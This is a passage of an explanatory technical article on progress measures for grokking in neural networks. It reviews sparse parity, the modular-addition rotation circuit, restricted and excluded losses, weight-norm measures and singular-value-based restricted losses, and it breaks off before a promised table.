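# Progress measures for training when the final mechanism is unknown

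## How progress measures were built for grokking, and what they needed to know

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute at points throughout a neural network's training to track the growth of an internal mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, and researchers call it a circuit once they have identified its parts. A network may fail on new inputs for thousands of training steps and then begin to succeed over a short stretch, even though the components behind that success had been growing all along. To build the best-known progress measures, researchers worked out how a finished network solved its task, then looked for the beginnings of the same solution in copies saved earlier in training. This method doesn't work for a network that is still training, or for a finished one whose workings remain unexplained.

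### Grokking and hidden progress

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, a score that is high when the network gives the right answers little probability. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Training loss is measured on the examples used to adjust the weights, and test loss on examples held back from training. A network with low training loss and high test loss has in effect memorised its examples without finding the rule behind them.

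Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on algorithmic tasks. Someone watching only the training and test losses during the long plateau would see nothing of interest and might reasonably stop the run.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure for such plateaus. It studied the sparse parity problem, in which each input is a string of n random values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at k fixed positions that the network has to find. This is hard because a guess that includes all but one of the right positions correlates with the label no better than a guess that includes none. Networks nevertheless learn the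 task, and their error typically stays near chance for a long time before it drops sharply.

Barak and colleagues showed that training makes gradual progress towards the relevant positions rather than stumbling on them at random. At initialisation, the average gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) is already somewhat larger at the relevant positions than at the irrelevant ones, a difference they call a Fourier gap. Training amplifies this difference step by step, but the loss barely changes until the end. For one idealised architecture, they proved that the error stays at 49% or above for nearly all of the time the network takes to learn. They also found evidence against random search. A random search would succeed most often at the very start, yet none of a million runs finished early. How long a run took depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which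 examples arrived in which order.

In this setting, they defined progress measures as "scalar quantities which are functions of the training algorithm's state" and which predict the time to successful convergence. They plotted two, the Fourier gap and the weight movement norm. The Fourier gap is defined in terms of the right positions, so computing it requires knowing them. The weight movement norm is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It can be computed from just two sets of weights, and it separates a run that is learning parity from a run on pure noise. But the choice of this measure came from theory, because the movement of the weights approximates the initial gradient, and the analysis had already shown that the initial gradient reveals the right positions.

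### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopted the idea but changed the method. Without a theorem about what training would amplify, they reverse-engineered a trained network and built the measures from what they found. They look for metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than behaviour does, but they drop the earlier requirement that a measure predict the time of success.

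The task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs (30%), and the rest served as the test set. It was a transformer with a single layer. An embedding matrix converted each number into 128 values, four attention heads carried information from the two inputs to the position where the answer appears, and 512 neurons and an output stage produced 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer was the one with the highest logit. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a full pass through the training pairs, with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay steadily shrinks all weights unless keeping them large reduces the loss. The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000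 epochs.

The network had learned, in effect, to add by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are placed at equal steps around a circle, adding two of them modulo 113 amounts to adding their angles, because full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. Each step is an angle of w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. The computation has three stages.

1. The embedding matrix turns the inputs a and b into sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb), for several frequencies at once.
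2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together, in accordance with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output stage computes, for every candidate answer c, the quantity cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and adds up the results over the frequencies.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is much lower than the right answer's. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. There are 56 distinct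 frequencies in all, because k and 113 − k are equivalent.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong for the field. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and candidate answers. Replacing the network's logits with that sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When the researchers removed the ten directions belonging to the key frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

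### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Once the key frequencies are known, computing the measures is almost mechanical. To compute the restricted loss at a checkpoint, one runs the checkpoint's network on all 12,769 input pairs and records the logits. A two-dimensional Fourier transform then rewrites the logits as a combination of waves in a and b. One keeps the constant term and the twenty terms for the key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each of the five), sets every other term to zero, transforms back and computes the loss. The result indicates how well the checkpoint would do using only its rotation circuit.

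To compute excluded loss, one instead deletes the key frequencies, keeps everything else and measures the loss on the training pairs alone. A memorised table of answers has no particular wavelength, so its contribution should spread over the whole Fourier spectrum, and deleting a few terms should barely affect it. The same deletion sharply raises the loss of a network that gets its training answers from the rotation circuit. Excluded loss therefore rises as the circuit takes over, which confuses people at first because a rising loss usually means something is wrong.

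Run over the saved checkpoints, the two curves divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | continues to fall | levels off |

The work attracted attention because of the middle row. For 8,000 epochs neither the training loss nor the test loss moved, while the network gradually switched from the memorised table to the rotation circuit for handling the training pairs. Test performance jumped afterwards, in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed what remained of the table, which had been masking a circuit that already worked. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of squared weights, which fell smoothly during circuit formation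 and steeply during cleanup, and this led them to explain grokking as driven by weight decay.

Two checks support the reading. In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Four further runs from different random starting weights showed the same three phases, with memorisation complete by about epoch 1,400 in every case, though the later phases came at different times. The measures are also based on interventions, since each value is obtained by removing part of the computation and testing what the rest can do. This is better evidence about a mechanism than a correlation between two curves.

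### Where hindsight enters

The researchers identified the key frequencies from the network after training had finished. In the mainline run, they inspected the embedding matrix and the map from neurons to logits. For the other runs, they applied a Fourier transform to that same map and took the frequencies with non-trivial coefficients. Each run needs its own frequencies because they change with the random initialization, and a restricted loss computed with the wrong ones would not be a meaningful progress measure. The four additional runs settled on 2, 9, 19 and 31; on 40, 44 and 53; on 31, 45, 49 and 52; and on 17, 32, 42 and 51. Two of these sets share no frequencies with the mainline run's five.

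Nanda and colleagues describe a partial workaround in a footnote, which is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies at every checkpoint and take the largest value. This doesn't require inspecting the final network, and they report that the curves look broadly similar, though they leave out the plots. The variant works without the list of five frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the circuit uses frequencies and that there are 56 candidates. The researchers learned this by noticing periodic patterns in the activations of trained networks and following them up with a good deal of manual work.

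The restricted loss also requires a Fourier transform over the complete grid of inputs, including every pair the network never saw in training. This takes very little compute for a task with 12,769 possible inputs, but no such grid exists for a system that reads ordinary text.

A measure built from the final mechanism is also biased, because it tracks only the precursors of that mechanism and misses anything that formed in mid-training and later disappeared. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of related tasks, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks with a small hidden layer sometimes acquired one component early and replaced it late in training with another that generalised better. A restricted loss derived from the final state of such a network would show the replacement and miss the original. The same concern applies to larger models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,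 a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another.

### Two limits, and whether the group-theory work removes one

Nanda and colleagues noted two limits of their work. Their measures are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, and larger models, with more and bigger circuits, would need automated analysis or task-independent measures. The researchers also had no general notion of a critical point, so they could not have predicted from the curves when the test loss would drop.

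The limit on timing is more serious if the aim is early warning. Someone who watched the restricted loss during training and saw it start to fall sometime after epoch 1,400 would have known that a rotation circuit was forming, but not whether the jump was 500 or 8,000 epochs away. No threshold on either curve would have let them predict this. Barak and colleagues' standard is that a progress measure predicts the time to convergence, and it's doubtful that restricted loss fully meets it. Restricted loss does track the growth of a mechanism before behaviour changes, which is the sense of "progress measure" that later work mostly adopts.

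The measures have limited scope even within modular addition. One supplementary measure is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, used here to measure how strongly a weight matrix concentrates on a few frequencies. In the networks that reached good test performance under weight decay, the embedding matrix had a Gini coefficient of at least 0.55. The researchers also trained networks without weight decay, using dropout instead, which switches neurons off at random during training. These networks also learned to add, with an accuracy of about 99.6% or better, but their embedding matrices had coefficients between 0.19 and 0.26. Someone who had calibrated the measure on the first group would have concluded that the second group had learned very little.

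Chughtai and colleagues noted that the technique might not generalise beyond one task, so they replicated it on another, composition in a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into a third. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons and no attention heads on 40% of the group's multiplication table for 250,000 epochs.

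They explain the learned algorithm with representation theory, which describes groups using matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network maps its inputs a and b to ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the earlier cosine.

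On the group of 120 rearrangements, the network used two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations (those that do not break up into smaller ones), known as sign and standard. Chughtai and colleagues defined restricted and excluded losses using these two in place of the key frequencies. They again found memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and test performance jumped only after the restricted loss had started to fall. In a separate run they saw two successive jumps because the network learned different representations at different times, which if anything makes the timing problem worse.

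The work of Chughtai and colleagues extends the measures from one task to a class of tasks, because mathematics supplies a complete list of candidate mechanisms for every finite group. Within that class, an analyst no longer has to discover the algorithm afresh but still has to find out which candidates a given network uses. Chughtai and colleagues did this by correlating the trained network's logits with each candidate and keeping those above a small threshold. Over 50 random starts on the same group, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. One can follow the correlation with all six non-trivial representations throughout training, as they do in their plots, much as one can try all 56 frequencies. Outside group composition there is no such list, so the measures do not extend to other tasks.

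According to Barez and colleagues, researchers still typically reverse-engineer the completed mechanism, derive a progress measure from it, and then evaluate that measure on earlier checkpoints. They add that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way.

### What each measure requires

The table orders the measures by how much one must know beforehand to use them, from most to least. It takes the position of someone who wants to measure progress now, while the training run is unfinished.

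| What one must have | Measures that require it |
|---|---|
| The full mechanism | Restricted and excluded loss as Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues built them |
| The final checkpoint, without an explanation of it | Restricted loss in which a general rule picks the components from the finished network; similarity of each checkpoint's activations to those of the last one |
| Held-out labelled data | Ordinary test loss; restricted loss in which the rule picks components afresh at each checkpoint |
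| Training data only | Local learning coefficient; similarity between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Weights only | Weight norm; weight movement norm |

The four families that avoid reverse-engineering all sit below the top row, though not all at the same level. Restricted losses built by a general rule need the most. The analyst doesn't have to name the components to keep, but computing a loss requires the right answers, and many natural rules use the finished network. Representation similarity measures how alike two checkpoints' internal activations are on the same inputs. It needs inputs but no answers, which is strictly less than its row implies. If one of the checkpoints is the final one, however, it belongs higher and can't be computed until the run is over. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a network's effective complexity by how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights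 shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. It needs the weights, the training data and the labels. A weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, needs only the weights.

Measures lower in the table are easier to obtain but usually less informative about what has changed, so the order isn't a ranking of quality. In the mainline run on modular addition, for example, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, and anyone could have computed it at epoch 5,000 without knowing how the network worked. But interpreting that fall as the growth of a circuit relied on the restricted and excluded losses, because the norm alone showed only that the weights were shrinking overall.

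The table also doesn't show how someone came to choose a measure. The Gini coefficient uses only weight matrices and would belong in the bottom row, except that it uses them after a Fourier transform, which makes sense only if one already suspects a circuit made of frequencies. Anyone can compute the weight movement norm, but its justification came from a theorem about parity. A measure is useful on an unfamiliar system only if computing it requires modest inputs and thinking of it requires modest prior knowledge.

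### Three meanings of "label-agnostic"

People describe measures that avoid such prior knowledge as label-agnostic, and the word hides at least three different claims.

A measure can be label-agnostic in the sense that computing it doesn't require specifying a mechanism, such as "rotation at frequency 14". Test loss and all four families above qualify. The variant of excluded loss that tries every frequency comes close, since it doesn't require choosing a particular frequency, but it doesn't qualify because it still assumes a circuit made of frequencies.

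Measuring progress without knowing the final mechanism can also mean measuring it without naming a goal. This is a separate requirement, because researchers can look for a named disposition without any theory of how the network implements it. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that a procedure extracts automatically from a plain-language description of a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can track movement along such a direction during fine-tuning, and this movement correlates strongly with the change in personality. But the method only covers traits that someone has thought to describe.

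It can also mean that the measure uses no test labels, which has little to do with the other two meanings. Excluded loss meets this criterion because it uses only training pairs, but it depends on more detailed knowledge of a mechanism than any other measure in the table. Test loss fails the criterion because it uses test labels, although it requires no knowledge of a mechanism.

For an unfamiliar system, the useful sense combines the first two, so that one can compute the measure without naming the mechanism or the goal that is forming. Whether the measure needs test labels determines how early one can apply it and to what kind of system.

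### Why a learned goal belongs with the unknown mechanisms

A goal here means the internal structure that determines which outcomes a system pursues, including in conditions unlike its training. Those unfamiliar conditions make goals harder to study than modular addition. In modular addition, the memorised table and the rotation circuit also gave the same answers on the training pairs and different answers elsewhere, but researchers could distinguish them using about 8,900 held-out pairs whose right answers were known.

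A learned goal doesn't come with such a test set. To write the labels, someone has to decide what the system should do in conditions that training did not cover. A low loss on those labels would usefully show that the system does the right thing in those conditions, but it wouldn't identify the goal, since several goals may lead to the same action in every test case. A high loss wouldn't show which of many wrong goals the system had acquired. For the transformer, there were for practical purposes only two candidates, and a mathematical fact separated them.

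Starting from the mechanism looks no easier. Representation theory lists the candidates for a finite group, but no theory lists the possible goals, so there is nothing to test one by one at each checkpoint. Reverse-engineering one trained system may not help with the next. Even on a task as small as composing rearrangements of five objects, networks with the same architecture and data learned different components in a different order when only the random initialization changed, and there is little reason to expect goals in much larger systems to be more uniform. The final checkpoint could help reconstruct when a goal formed, but it comes too late to prevent the goal from forming.

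## Measures computed from the weights alone

The simplest measure that needs nothing but a checkpoint's weights is their norm,

‖W‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

with one term for every weight. A network with just two weights, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5. The calculation needs no data and takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, far less work than a single training step.

It is useful to log the norm of each weight matrix separately, because the norm of the whole network can be computed from these (as the square root of the sum of their squares) but cannot be split back into them afterwards. Raw norms also grow with the number of weights, so *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) divides the norm by the one the network has under a standard random initialisation. The baseline needs to be stated, because a run whose starting weights are eight times the standard size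 begins at 8 by this convention but at 1 if the baseline is the run's own starting point.

### Why a shrinking norm might mean generalisation

Liu and colleagues measured how well a network can do at a given weight norm. They rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every training step, so that training could change only their direction. They repeated this for many norms and plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss is L-shaped, high below a critical norm and close to zero above it. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near the critical norm. Above that norm, the test loss rises while the training loss stays near zero, because many networks with large weights fit the training examples but do poorly on others.

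This gives a simple account of grokking. A network with large weights quickly finds a memorised solution, where the training loss is almost flat and only weight decay still moves the weights. The norm then shrinks roughly as w(t) = w₀e^(−γt), where γ is the strength of the decay. It reaches the critical value w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the wait. On the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the time to generalise did vary as 1/γ over roughly two orders of magnitude. The norm rose to a peak while the network was memorising and had dropped below its starting value by the time the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

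Grokking had to be induced on other tasks. On images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), it appeared when the training set was cut from 60,000 images to 1,000 and the starting weights were enlarged. On movie reviews, grokking was weak even with starting weights at six times the standard scale. A network that predicts a property of molecules grokked without weight decay from starting weights at three times the standard scale, so something else must have been regularising it.

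The L and U curves don't explain why the solution that generalises should have a lower norm than the memorised ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can lower its loss further by making its logits larger. This usually takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits per unit of norm, and a more efficient circuit should end up stronger. A memorised table has to grow with every example added to the training set, but a general rule covers new examples without growing. So as the training set grows, the rule's efficiency should stay constant and the table's should fall. Grokking happens when the rule is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

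The efficiency claim was tested on networks with only one kind of circuit. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and these needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the training set grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation circuit needed the same norm at every training set size.

The theory also implies a critical training-set size, below which memorising is more efficient than learning the rule. This led to two predictions. The first is ungrokking: a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too small a subset of the same data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs in modular addition, then kept training them on subsets, and test accuracy fell to near zero once the subset was small enough. The threshold was sharp and, as predicted, did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second is semi-grokking,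 a delayed rise to middling accuracy when the memorising and generalising circuits are about equally efficient, which the theory allows but does not strictly require. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly semi-grokked.

These correct predictions are impressive, but the critical dataset size is not fixed. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while ungrokking networks settled at 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified. They also say the theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay, since grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

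In one randomly picked run from the same experiments, the norm peaked by step 200 and then fell, long before the test loss began to drop around step 3,500. Checkpoints every thousand steps would have missed the peak, so it makes sense to save them more often early in a run than later.

### Grokking while the norm rises

*Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) describes a network that grokked while its weight norm grew throughout training, which is evidence against the claim that falling into a critical zone causes generalisation. The experiment used the MNIST setup from *Omnigrok* but subtracted a tiny multiple (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the sum of squared weights from the loss, which rewards larger weights. The network still fitted its 1,000 training images first and generalised much later.

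*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites Golechha's result as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha's settings include a weight decay of 0.01. The added term probably outweighed the decay because the optimiser, AdamW, applies weight decay directly but divides every gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny term can dominate once the rest of the gradient has vanished. Golechha found the term's multiplier by manual search, and the case is artificial. It disproves the claim that generalisation requires a falling norm, but it doesn't show how often the two occur separately in ordinary runs.

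In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a small feed-forward network on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), which favours solutions with many zeros. Another was the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours low-rank matrices. The network grokked under both. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose even though the network generalised.

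Their theorem explains this. Under certain conditions on the starting point, a network trained with a small penalty first fits the training data. The penalty then drives the weights towards the solution that still fits the data with the smallest value of the penalised quantity. This takes a further number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If solutions with a small value of that quantity generalise, the result is grokking. So the quantity worth logging is the one the training setup penalises, which is the ordinary norm only under weight decay.

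Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, doubt that shrinking the weights suffices even then. In their analysis of modular arithmetic, weight decay makes the embeddings of the numbers uniform, and how much this improves test accuracy depends on which pairs were in the training set. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, excluding blocks of pairs from training and drawing the training set at random from the rest. The best test accuracy was 99% when they excluded a square of about 30 × 30 pairs, 79% with a 45 × 45 square, and 57% with a 60 × 60 square. When they excluded every pair whose first number was among roughly the first 67, accuracy never passed 8% and grokking disappeared, which is unsurprising because the network never saw those numbers in first position. There is no reason to expect that a norm curve would have revealed these limits on accuracy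 in advance.

A proposed alternative is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖, where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i and p is the modulus. It followed the test loss closely for four moduli. But it depends on the order of the numbers, so using it requires already having a guess about what kind of structure to look for. It also shrinks whenever the embeddings shrink, whatever their arrangement. In transformers with more layers, it kept falling while the test accuracy swung up and down.

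### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by intervening on the norm. They first trained small feed-forward networks normally on modular addition with weight decay, and recorded the norm at which test accuracy reached 90%. For addition modulo 59, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the pairs. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate shifted it by less than 1%, although the time to reach 90% accuracy changed sevenfold.

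This looks like a threshold. They then took networks that had memorised their training pairs but not yet generalised, and rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the usual grokking value. The table gives results for sixteen runs at each setting.

| Norm held at (multiple of the usual grokking norm) | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
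| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so none of these values is a threshold for grokking. The delay before grokking roughly doubles for each extra 10% of norm up to about 1.25 times the usual value, and grows more slowly after that. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back. The last row also shows how short experiments can mislead. None of the networks at 1.30 times the usual norm grokked within 20,000 steps, and the same group had earlier taken this to mean that a high norm prevents grokking.

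This is a plausible way to reconcile the two camps, though it comes from a preprint on small networks. The result from normal training is more useful for early warning. After seeing a network grok at a norm of 55, one can expect a similar network with the same task and weight decay to grok near 55 too, and can see how far its norm still has to fall. But the figure fell from 63 to 49 as the weight decay rose from 0.3 to 3, and rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97. On sparse parity it also drifted with the amount of training data. A kind of system that nobody has trained before has no such reference value.

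### Substitutes for the norm

Golechha proposed three replacement measures and plotted them for both MNIST runs, the one with a falling norm and the one with a rising norm. Only the second measure can be computed from the weights alone.

Activation sparsity is the fraction of a layer's activations that fall below a small threshold τ, averaged over the training inputs. It levelled off just before test accuracy rose in both runs, and it is the only one of the three measures reported to change before test accuracy did. Computing it requires running the model on inputs and choosing τ.

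Absolute weight entropy is

H(W) = −Σ |w| log |w|,

summed over the weights of a layer. It stayed flat during memorisation and dropped sharply with generalisation in both runs. The name is generous, because the weights don't sum to one and H is therefore not the entropy of anything. It also changes with scale: doubling every weight turns H into 2H − 2 log 2 · Σ|w|. And the term −|w| log |w| is largest at |w| = 1/e, or about 0.37, and gets smaller on either side, so H can fall because weights are shrinking towards zero or because some of them are growing past 0.37. That may be part of why it fell in both runs, one with shrinking weights and one with growing ones. Dividing each |w| by the layer's total first would give a true entropy that ignores uniform rescaling, but that is a different measure from the one Golechha tested.

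The third measure is approximate local circuit complexity. One sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero and measures how much the network's output probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) summed over the inputs. A low value means that the outputs change little. Despite its name, the measure does not identify a circuit. Its value depends on which weights are removed, so averaging over several random draws is sensible. Because it is a sum, values from different checkpoints are comparable only when computed on the same inputs.

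Golechha claims that all three measures correlate with grokking more strongly than the norm does, but supports this with only a few plotted curves, from MNIST and, in less detail, from movie reviews, and computes no correlation. The measures look worth logging, but the evidence is too thin to rely on them for prediction yet.

Effective rank, a more principled candidate, estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses. One common version divides each singular value σᵢ by the sum of all of them to get pᵢ, then computes exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equal singular values give 4, while one value of 1 and three of 0.01 give about 1.2. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the result. Effective rank should fall as a network learns the rotation circuit for modular addition, because the circuit's five key frequencies occupy only ten directions of the embedding. Someone tracking the rank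 could notice the fall without knowing about the frequencies. The fall would presumably be smaller or absent in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout, whose embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies.

Experiments by Notsawo and colleagues with the nuclear norm show that pushing a network towards low rank can produce delayed generalisation, but they do not show that rank falls before test accuracy rises without that pressure. Gu and colleagues count work by Yunis and colleagues on the spectral dynamics of weights (how their singular values change during training) among recent attempts at a more unified account of progress measures.

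### What goes wrong in practice

Part of any fall in the weight norm comes from the optimiser's weight decay, whatever the network has learned. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which are common settings in these experiments, the norm would halve about every 700 steps if gradient updates did not oppose the decay. It helps to plot the logarithm of the norm next to a straight line with that slope. Where the curve falls more slowly than the line, the training loss is keeping the weights larger than decay alone would, and this difference is more informative than the fall itself. The line depends on the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, so curves from runs with different settings are not directly comparable.

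The norm can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. For a neuron with no bias and one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this rescaling raises the norm from about 1.4 to about 10. It also changes weight entropy, and it can change effective rank because it alters the relative sizes of a matrix's rows and columns.

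The total weight norm is a less reliable measure in networks with normalisation layers, which are standard in transformers. These layers rescale activations to a fixed size, so the scale of the weights feeding into them has little or no effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer with such layers, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% across training-set sizes. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalisation and still sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3 to 5%. But holding that norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, so even the output matrix had only a weak effect on timing.

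For anyone interested in what a network is learning, the most serious failure is that a fall in norm doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. In the run whose norm peaked at step 200, Varma and colleagues found that the memorised table and the rotation circuit both grew stronger until step 1,500, while the norm was already falling. They suspect that training was clearing out weights that neither circuit used. The level of the norm doesn't identify the mechanism either, because memorising networks spanned a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and at the extremes some were more efficient. On their theory, a network also moves towards the more efficient circuit when it ungroks, so its norm could fall while it forgets the rule. To find out which circuit was growing stronger, they had to project the logits onto the 56 possible frequencies, which they could do only because Nanda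 and colleagues had already worked out the algorithm. They warn that this method tends to overstate the rotation circuit and understate the table.

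## Restricted losses whose components are chosen by a general rule

A restricted loss is more informative than a weight norm because it tests what one part of the network can do alone. Nanda and colleagues knew which part to keep because they had worked out the algorithm. When the algorithm is unknown, one can choose the part by a fixed rule, such as keeping the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. This works on any network, but the strongest directions aren't always the ones that matter for the task.

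### Building the measure

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along one direction v, multiplies it by a number σ (the singular value) and outputs the result along another direction u. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the first k add up to the matrix of rank k (one built from only k pieces) that is closest to the original.

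The restricted loss at a checkpoint is the loss after replacing W with its first k pieces and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The matching excluded loss is the loss after deleting those k pieces from W instead. Computing both at every checkpoint gives two curves and doesn't require knowing what the pieces do.

The same method works on activations and on the path the weights take during training. For activations, one records a layer's activations on many inputs, subtracts their average, and decomposes the result into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For the path, one writes each checkpoint as a long list of numbers, subtracts the starting weights, and finds the directions along which the network moved furthest. Decomposing a weight matrix requires only one checkpoint and no data, while activations require inputs and a path requires a history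 of checkpoints.

### The ten directions of the modular-addition network

The transformer that adds modulo 113 is a good test because we know the mechanism it learned. The matrix that maps its 512 neurons to its 113 logits could have rank up to 113 but is close to rank 10. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from the sine and cosine directions of the five key frequencies, leaving a residual with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

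| What remains of the neurons' activity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss. For comparison, guessing uniformly would score ln 113, or about 4.73.

Nanda and colleagues found these directions with a Fourier transform, but a singular value decomposition of the finished network should find nearly the same space. The best rank-10 approximation can't have a larger residual than theirs, so it too must leave less than 0.55% of the norm. Unless one of their ten directions is very weak, the ten strongest directions must then span almost the same space, and the two losses should be close to those in the table. The decomposition would not provide the explanation, because the sine and cosine of one frequency have similar strengths, and when two singular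 values are nearly equal, the decomposition can return any mixture of the two directions. The loss depends only on the space the directions span, so it would be right even if no single direction looked like a wave.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested singular directions on similar one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. They truncated one matrix at a time and counted how many directions it needed to keep 99% of the network's test accuracy. At the end of training, the embedding matrix needed about 8 of its 97. This is the expected number, because most of the matrix's Fourier power was in about four frequencies, and each frequency takes a sine and a cosine. Truncating to the strongest directions preserved 99.7% of the accuracy, while random subspaces of the same size reduced it to about 1%, which is chance. So at the end of training,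 a rule that doesn't use Fourier analysis finds the circuit's directions.

### What the rule finds before the network generalises

The final network is the easy case, because weight decay has already removed most of what the circuit doesn't need. Mehendale and Chopra also saved a checkpoint every 250 steps in 29 runs that grokked. All 29 fitted their training pairs within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, which they define as the first step with at least 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

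At each checkpoint they counted the fewest directions of a matrix needed to reproduce the network's outputs to within 10%. This measure fixes the tolerance and finds k, whereas a restricted loss fixes k and measures the loss. They also computed the Fourier-based restricted and excluded losses on the training pairs, so the measures can be compared directly. The table gives averages over the 29 runs, with the count for the matrix that feeds the neurons.

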